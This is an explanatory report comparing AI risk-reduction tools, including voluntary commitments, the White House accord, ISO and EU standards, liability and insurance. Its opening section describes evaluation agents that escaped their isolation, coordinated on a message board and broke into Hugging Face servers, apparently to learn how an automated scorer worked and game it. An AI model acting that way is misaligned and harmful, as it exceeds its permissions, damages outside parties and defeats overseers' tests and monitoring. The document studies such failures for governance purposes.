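# Tools for reducing AI risk compared: norms, standards, licensing, stress tests, liability, compensation and insurance

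## What the tools are for and how to compare them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can harm both its users and people who have never dealt with the company that made it. The harms range from an unfair rejection by hiring software to, in the worst forecasts, accidents that kill very large numbers of people. Governments address part of the risk by restricting conduct directly, such as by banning particular uses. Societies also have less direct tools. Industries settle on norms and write technical standards. Governments license companies or the auditors who inspect them. Regulators and companies run stress tests, victims sue, and insurers and compensation funds pay for losses. Economists and lawyers have long compared such tools in older industries and have more recently begun to do so for AI.

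### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running code as it goes. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws with some of their usual safeguards off. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and, for the most part, from one another. The agents got around both barriers through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Over several days, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data.

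Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made answers. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to fool.

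OpenAI already had monitors that could have helped prevent this breach. They read the models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour while studying the incident. There were human failures too. One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled an outage of the same internal service in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. A licence condition or an insurer's requirement that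 monitoring cover internal tests might have closed the gap. A stress test of the isolation might have helped less than hoped, because OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

It is less clear who would pay for the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days later, and The Record, in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, expected questions about liability and disclosure to follow. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue.

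Other developers could learn from the accident largely because OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI let the outside investigators onto its premises for six days, but it decided which dates the investigation covered and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model access for its experiments. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by a worry that a report that made trouble for OpenAI might deter other companies from inviting investigators in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, soon after OpenAI first disclosed its role, METR called for a more regular process in which companies would log such incidents systematically and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones, or at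 least review the investigation.

### Why companies left alone take too little care

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and gained nothing from them. Economists call harm like this an externality because it falls on people who did not choose the activity and are not compensated. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) treats externalities as the primary market failure in AI risk, because developers and their customers get most of the benefits while outsiders bear most of the risk.

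A formula shows where the outsiders drop out. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write an investor's valuation of an AI project as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. The formula covers only the investor's own money, so a loss to strangers counts only if a court, a regulator or an insurer turns it into a cost for the company.

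Customers are in a better position than strangers to push a company toward safety. In *Liability for Accidents*, a dictionary article, the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell (2008) reasons that if buyers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and the maker would have the right incentive without any lawsuits. Buyers rarely know that much, but they still put some pressure on the maker. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, by Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, therefore sees much less need for outside correction with small risks and with accidents that hurt a product's own users. It finds the largest gap between private incentives and public interest in catastrophes that strike outsiders.

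A separate problem is that safety research is a public good, and markets usually supply too little of such goods. Once published, a method for keeping agents inside their permissions can serve every developer at no extra cost, and its inventor will struggle to keep others from copying it. Trout adds that the research has high upfront fixed costs, which the company funding it pays alone while sharing the results. Weil concludes that liability can make a company pay for the harm it does but cannot reward it for knowledge that protects others. Prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy are better suited to that.

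Competition makes both problems worse. After the incident OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which by its own account brought significant costs and delays. A rival that skips such a pause gains an advantage, so even a company that would like to spend more on safety has a reason to wait for the others. Weil gives an example that courts could not remedy, in which a developer publishes details of its model, trailing companies catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives each company some reason to be careful, but a weak one, because it would bear only a share of the damage and cannot stop a careless competitor from causing it.

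People on every side of the market also lack information. Buyers cannot easily tell a safe model from a risky one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, policymakers have limited access to facts about how developers test and monitor their systems, and no standardised external audits exist for developers' safety frameworks. Developers may not know the risks of their own systems either. OpenAI's leaders did not grasp in early July what one of their own teams had seen in May, and Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry full of venture-backed companies. Disclosure rules can pass on what a company knows, but they do little about dangers it has not noticed, which take testing and investigation to find.

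### The seven tools

Lawyers separate tools that apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*) from tools that apply after it (*ex post*). Who enforces a tool also matters, because a public authority has powers and faces political pressures that private parties do not. The table classifies each tool by timing and enforcer.

| Tool | What it is | When it acts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | An expectation of conduct, including a public voluntary commitment, that no court or agency enforces | Before harm | Private: peers, customers, staff, the press |
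| Technical standard | An agreed written specification of a process, test or level of performance | Before harm | Private, unless a law requires compliance |
| Licence | Official permission without which an activity is unlawful and which the authority can withdraw | Before harm | Public, though the state may license private auditors to do the checking |
| Stress test | An exercise that puts a system, company or sector through a specified adverse scenario to see whether it holds | Before harm | Private if a company tests itself, public if a supervisor orders the test |
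| Civil liability | A legal duty to pay for harm done to others | After harm | Mixed: victims sue, public courts decide |
| Compensation fund | A pool of money that pays victims who meet set criteria, often without proof of fault | After harm | Usually public, sometimes an industry body |
| Insurance | A contract by which an insurer takes on specified losses in return for a premium | Before harm through price and conditions, after it through payment | Private, unless a law makes cover compulsory |

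The timing column needs careful reading. Courts award damages after an accident, but the prospect of paying them can change what a company does years earlier, and economists value liability mainly for this effect. A compensation fund may pay victims promptly but have no effect on how careful companies are if they contribute nothing to it, or contribute the same amount whatever they do.

### When regulation beats liability

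Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether society should control a risk mainly through lawsuits or mainly through safety rules that a public authority sets in advance, such as licences and mandatory standards. They are who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

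The case for liability is stronger when companies understand their own risks better than any official does. A regulator who knows little may demand useless precautions and overlook good ones, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can use what it knows to choose its own. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of the relevant knowledge. But Shavell's argument applies only to knowledge that somebody uses, so the warnings at OpenAI that led to no action weaken this case for liability. An agency that sees incidents at every developer might also spot a pattern that no single company can.

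How well liability deters harm also depends on the injurer's wealth. A company cannot lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent a harm larger than its assets (economists call such a company judgment-proof). A regulator can require precautions regardless of the company's wealth.

The chance of escaping suit matters even for a rich company. Victims may not know who hurt them, as Hugging Face did not for five days. They may each lose too little to hire a lawyer, or discover the harm only years later. In AI cases they may also be unable to prove what happened. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) collects the arguments on this point: the systems are technically and legally opaque, their developers often cannot foresee the specific harm, and litigation needs expensive experts. Weil thinks election interference using AI is unlikely to produce a lawsuit at all.

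In theory, courts have a partial remedy when an injurer ends up liable for only a fraction *q* of the harm it does. They can multiply damages by 1/*q*, so that the expected payment again equals the harm. If *q* is one quarter, damages for a $1m injury would be $4m. But someone has to estimate *q*, and the multiplied award can exceed what the company owns.

Either liability or regulation can cost more to administer. The legal system spends money on a case only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. But litigation is expensive, and Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that administration costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Supervision need not cost a great deal if it covers only the few frontier developers, but it would if it covered every business that uses AI.

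In 1984 Shavell concluded from these four considerations that existing practice was broadly sensible. Society leaves the typical accident mainly to the courts and directly regulates major hazards to health and the environment. AI poses both kinds of risk. A faulty AI tool that loses money for one identifiable business looks like an ordinary liability case. An accident at a frontier developer that costs more than the company is worth looks much more like the hazards he assigned to regulation, even though the regulator would start out knowing less than the company. Society can also combine liability and regulation, which is often the better choice in formal models.

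### Six criteria

Shavell's framework compares two tools by how much harm they reduce for the money spent. Comparing seven tools requires more criteria, and six cover most of the important differences.

Prevention means lowering the chance or size of harm, and compensation means paying victims in full and without long delay. A tool can be good at one and poor at the other. Kaminski points out that risk regulation, the kind of before-harm rules that American and European lawmakers have favoured for AI, typically does nothing to compensate injured people. Shavell argues that if compensation were the only aim, society should abolish the liability system and rely on insurance, which pays victims far more cheaply. On this argument, the cost of lawsuits is justified only because they make injurers more careful.

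Tools also differ in whether they produce information. A lawsuit can make a company's internal records public, and an insurer that pays claims builds up data on losses. Kaminski criticizes the lighter forms of AI risk regulation for lacking the feedback of lawsuits, where each new injury gives a court a reason to reconsider what counts as adequate care.

Adaptability is how easily the demands on companies can change as the technology does. Trout regards AI as a classic case of the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. A detailed statute may be out of date within a year of passage, whereas an insurer can change a premium when the policy is renewed.

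Cost includes the expense of running the tool, precautions that turn out not to be worth taking, and the loss when caution delays something useful. The last criterion is resistance to capture. Capture happens when an industry gets its overseers to serve its own interests. Kaminski warns that attempts to make risk regulation more responsive tend to invite capture, because they bring regulators and companies into closer contact. Making a tool more adaptable can therefore make its overseers less independent. Private overseers face the same pressure. METR, for example, openly acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies it investigates.

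### A running example

A hypothetical developer with $10bn in assets makes the incentives easier to compare. Each year, its most capable model has a 0.2% chance of causing an accident that does $100bn of harm to outsiders. The company could cut that chance to 0.1% by spending $50m a year on a precaution, perhaps better isolation and monitoring of its internal tests.

In Shavell's standard model, the precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the total expected cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is yearly spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm an accident would cause. Society does best when this total is as small as possible.

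| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $0 | $50m |
| Expected harm | 0.2% × $100bn = $200m | 0.1% × $100bn = $100m |
| Total expected cost per year | $200m | $150m |

The precaution prevents $100m in expected harm and costs $50m, so society is better off if the company takes it. If nobody can make the company pay for accidents, the precaution costs it $50m and saves it nothing, so it declines. If the company had to pay for every accident in full, and could, the precaution would save it $100m in expected payments, so it would accept. With only $10bn, however, it could cover just a tenth of the harm.

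The example rests on three assumptions. The first is that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 0.1% chance of losing $100bn the same as a certain loss of $100m. Real managers may be more cautious than that, or much less cautious if they think they are in a race for survival.

The example also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Frontier AI has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power. But the decision does not require exact probabilities. At $100bn of harm, the precaution pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 0.05 percentage points, half the reduction in the example. Experts who disagree widely about the starting risk could still agree on the precaution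 if they agreed that it cuts the risk by at least that much.

The assumption that money can measure the harm is the hardest to defend. Courts and insurers routinely put imperfect prices on injuries and deaths, but nobody has a convincing price for a corrupted election. An accident that killed most of humanity would leave no functioning court to award damages and few people to receive them, so for such harms the $100bn is only a placeholder for a loss that no payment could compensate.

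## Norms and voluntary commitments

A developer that never has to pay for accidents has no financial reason to buy the $50m precaution in the running example. A norm can create one without any law. The developer publicly promises to take the precaution, outsiders watch whether it does, and it loses something it values if it breaks the promise. Customers may leave for a rival, researchers may resign, and other companies may exclude it from joint work.

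### How a promise can bind

Suppose the developer would save $50m by breaking its promise, but being found out would cost it $200m in lost business and departing staff. If outsiders have a chance *d* of finding out, breaking the promise has an expected cost of *d* × $200m. The developer keeps its word if that exceeds $50m, so *d* must be above one in four.

Secrecy lowers *d*, because much of the conduct that matters in frontier AI happens inside the company before any customer sees the product. For example, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have noticed the gap in its monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

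The $200m loss from exposure falls as rivals drop the precaution. If every competitor has dropped it, customers have no safer company to move to, and the loss might be only $40m. The developer would then break its promise even if it were certain to be caught. Vague wording also weakens a promise, because outsiders cannot expose a breach if it is unclear what counts as one.

### The 2023 White House commitments

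In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and encourage outsiders to report flaws. The other promises covered labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. All the promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

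In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The 16 companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Peer pressure within the forum may explain part of the difference, but some of the promises made little sense for the companies outside it, several of which barely develop their own models.

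Companies complied most readily where a promise required little of them or helped sales. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. On the security of model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was about 17% (the paper also gives 22.9%, but its company scores fit the lower figure). The 92.2% average for content labelling overstates compliance, since half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly passed by default.

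These scores measure disclosure, which is an imperfect guide to conduct. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight headings, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to keep the details secret. The scoring was lenient in other places. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with child-safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also do not show whether a company would have done the same things without promising anything. None of the 30 indicators covered the isolation of internal tests, an area in which OpenAI, the top scorer, failed in July 2026.

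Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and the wording left unclear what "empowering" a safety team or "advancing" privacy requires. The July 2023 round covered models more powerful than the industry's best, while the September round covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. They recommend precise promises, tailored to each kind of company, with a public report on implementation after about six months.

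The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, later graded seven companies on their safety practices in general in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the best overall mark, a C+. None of the companies got above a D for planning against existential risks.

### Seoul and the dropped pause pledge

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was more demanding on paper. Each would publish a safety framework naming the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. These frameworks typically list dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for these capabilities and ties each one to safeguards that must be in place before it develops the model further or deploys it.

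The weakness is that the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. It can also rewrite the framework. Anthropic published one of the first frameworks in September 2023, pledging to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but replaced that version in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

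Anthropic made this change openly, in response to competition from rivals. A reasonable argument for the new position is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But if that is right, a solo pledge to pause was always of little use, because the company would want to abandon it in a close race, when a pause matters most. A pledge that took effect only when the other leading developers made the same one would avoid this problem, provided that each could check on the others.

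### Outside evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this at once. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

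Anthropic announced its first arrangement with independent evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or competitors if made public, so a trusted outsider has to read it and publish a reasoned conclusion.

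An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, works in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish. NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets.

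Amodei compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges, writing a month before the terms came out, rejected the comparison because a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and is socially too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

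The October terms address part of this criticism. A team that can publish without approval makes a broken promise more likely to become public, and expelling the team would be a public signal too. But the company still decides who evaluates it, for how long and with what access. The terms also cover only one developer, so they do little about rivals until those rivals adopt similar terms.

### The White House accord

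On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments.

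All six companies that signed the White House AI accord made the same promises. The accord sets out four layers of control, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. Officials and the companies added dates at a meeting on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

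| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
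| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards and best practices. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

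The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date much more easily than whether it has "advanced" privacy. But a company could meet every deadline with a poor audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

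Trump and six tech companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety", as MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports.

The public cannot read another of the administration's voluntary arrangements. In early August 2026, leading developers agreed to a framework under which the government can review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the terms would stay private for the time being. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's own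 part in the reviews. While the text is secret, the government can punish a company for ignoring it, but customers and the press cannot. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration used export controls in June to force two of Anthropic's models out of public access.

### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Two older American industries that began to regulate themselves after disasters show how much voluntary commitments depend on enforcement. In the chemical industry, the disaster was a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical makers' association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, which required members to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its first decade, the programme had no compulsory outside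 inspection, and the association did not expel members for poor performance.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not cut their emissions faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, such a programme attracts companies that want a good reputation without the effort. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

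Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to inspect each plant about every two years, and it grades what they find. The industry's chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study, takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

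Shame among peers was not always enough. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives left. Rees treats the commission's power to close a plant as essential to the institute's influence. The operators' jointly owned insurer adds financial pressure by considering the institute's grades when it sets premiums.

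American nuclear plants became more reliable over the following decades. Most observers give the institute some of the credit, though its effect is hard to separate from that of tougher federal regulation over the same years. Most nuclear operators were utilities with regional monopolies, so unlike AI developers, they could share their mistakes without losing customers to the operators that learned from them.

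The AI accord falls between the two cases. Unlike early Responsible Care, it requires outside assessment, but it has no shared grades, common inspectorate or regulator with a settled power to shut down a dangerous operation. Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by making cover depend on keeping such promises.

### The argument over self-policing

Norms have advantages while a technology is changing quickly. The six companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and few legislatures could have passed a law on frontier AI in that time. Companies can also try different methods, drop those that fail, and follow one set of practices in countries with different laws. Legislators can then base laws on the practices that work. The accord allows for this, and some signatories want to go further. Amodei, for example, has called for mandatory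 third-party testing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The Trump administration's case for a hands-off policy toward commercial AI rests partly on competition with China. Its action plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* summarizes the administration's reasoning that such a policy offered the best chance of winning. When Trump announced the accord, he added that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to examine them. He praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen and expected agencies such as the Justice Department and the FBI to catch those who misuse the technology. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that progress in AI had made the House's earlier legislative proposals obsolete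 and that consensus was elusive. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports both men's remarks.

Shavell's case for liability also relies on companies' superior knowledge, but under liability they have a reason to use that knowledge because they may have to pay damages. The accord adds no such cost. Complexity also makes it harder for customers and journalists to catch a broken promise, so it weakens the case for norms as well as for regulation. The promise to prosecute misuse does little about accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

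Critics of the accord concentrate on incentives. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Pascal's "only" may go too far, since the nuclear operators' peer reviews seem to have added something that federal inspectors could not provide. But the institute could rely on a regulator able to close a plant, and the accord's signatories face no comparable authority if an auditor reports that their controls do not work.

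## Technical standards

The White House accord commits six companies to an outside assessment of their controls, but it does not name a test or a passing result. Technical standards provide these details. In older industries, they specify how thick a boiler's wall must be or how a laboratory measures exhaust fumes. AI has many standards for how a company should organise its work but very few for how a model must behave.

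### From proposal to certificate

Many formal AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A national standards body or a committee proposes a standard, and the relevant committee votes on whether to develop it. Experts from the national bodies write a draft, then revise it in response to comments until they reach consensus, which doesn't require unanimity but does require that no important group sustain its opposition. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years and may confirm, revise or withdraw it.

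A company that wants a certificate for an ISO standard pays a private firm to audit it, since ISO does not certify anyone itself. Certificates for management standards usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write many of the EU's standards, follow similar stages. It is hard to find out who sits on JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. The European Commission, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be roughly right if the independents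 include consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

An expert's employer usually pays for their time and travel, which favours large companies. The EU offsets this a little. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one programme has given over €7m to more than 900 European standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each. Other grants help standards bodies pay for expertise they lack. The bodies also earn money by selling the finished standards.

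Industry has a large role in setting the standards, but this does not prove that it controls the result. The Commission argues that the work needs engineers who know the technology, and that companies are the main users of the standards. An association of small businesses leads the working group for the AI Act's quality-management standard. ANEC, a consumer organisation, contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

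### Processes, tests and performance

A management-process standard sets out the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation needs. One example is EN 18286, the European quality-management standard, which covers how providers of AI systems should define, run and maintain their quality systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

A test-method standard specifies how to measure something but does not set a passing score. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, such as a program that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased. Two laboratories that follow it should produce comparable results.

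A performance standard sets the level of performance a system must meet. For example, under the digital identity guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2017, a biometric login system, such as one using face recognition, could mistake a stranger for the account holder at most once in 1,000 comparisons.

A management-process standard would require the developer in the running example to record how it decided about the $50m precaution, but the developer could refuse the precaution and still comply. A performance standard could require its test environment to withstand a specified set of escape attempts, whatever that cost. There is no agreed set of attempts for frontier models yet. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment it had validated, so withstanding a weak set of attempts would give false assurance.

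### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known management standard for AI, in December 2023. It requires a company's leaders to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must assess its risks and its systems' possible effects on people and society, then choose controls to deal with them. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, correct failures and have its leaders review the results.

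A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in the part of the business that the company submitted for audit. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may deceive users or help with an attack, and the auditor need not test for either. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate is evidence about how the company manages risk, but it does not establish that any particular Claude model is safe.

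A company's quality system can pass audits even when its product is substandard. The German firm TÜV Rheinland repeatedly audited and approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Even without fraud, an AI company may follow every procedure and still fail to notice a dangerous capability.

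The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality-management system. It found basic differences in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards broadly define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company can therefore manage risks to its own objectives well while leaving outsiders exposed to harm, although ISO/IEC 42001's assessment of effects on people narrows this gap.

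NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is looser still. It has no certificate and strictly requires nothing. It groups its advice under four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is accountable and build a culture that takes risk seriously.
- **Map:** work out how people will use a system and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, act on them and plan for incidents.

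NIST added a supplement on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework in 2024. The framework is easy to adopt because companies can pick the parts that suit them. For the same reason, customers learn very little from a company's claim to follow it unless the company explains which parts it follows and what its tests found.

### AIUC-1 and its author's interest

In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for the AI agents that businesses use. It covers areas including security, reliability and privacy. Certification involves a review of policies and technical tests in which testers try, for example, to make an agent leak data or take unauthorised actions. The tests recur at least every quarter, so a certificate is better evidence of the agent's recent behaviour than one for ISO/IEC 42001.

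The company also arranges insurance for agents that meet its standard, so it has a reason to find out which safeguards prevent claims. But it gains when more customers qualify, and the insurers behind the policies bear much of the cost if the standard is too lenient. Outside experts contribute to AIUC-1, but the company controls the text. Published data comparing the insurance claims of certified and uncertified agents would best address doubts about its independence.

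### How a voluntary standard gains force

The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, says governments can use standards to establish best practices, require their suppliers to comply with them, and write them into regulation. Private customers can also require compliance. A bank, for example, can require certification in its contract for an AI product, so that a supplier that lets its certificate lapse breaks the contract. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early in NIST's work on AI agents, because the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

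Courts can also give a standard force. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what careful companies do. In the American case of *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that meets a weak AI standard could lose on the same reasoning, unless a statute makes compliance a defence.

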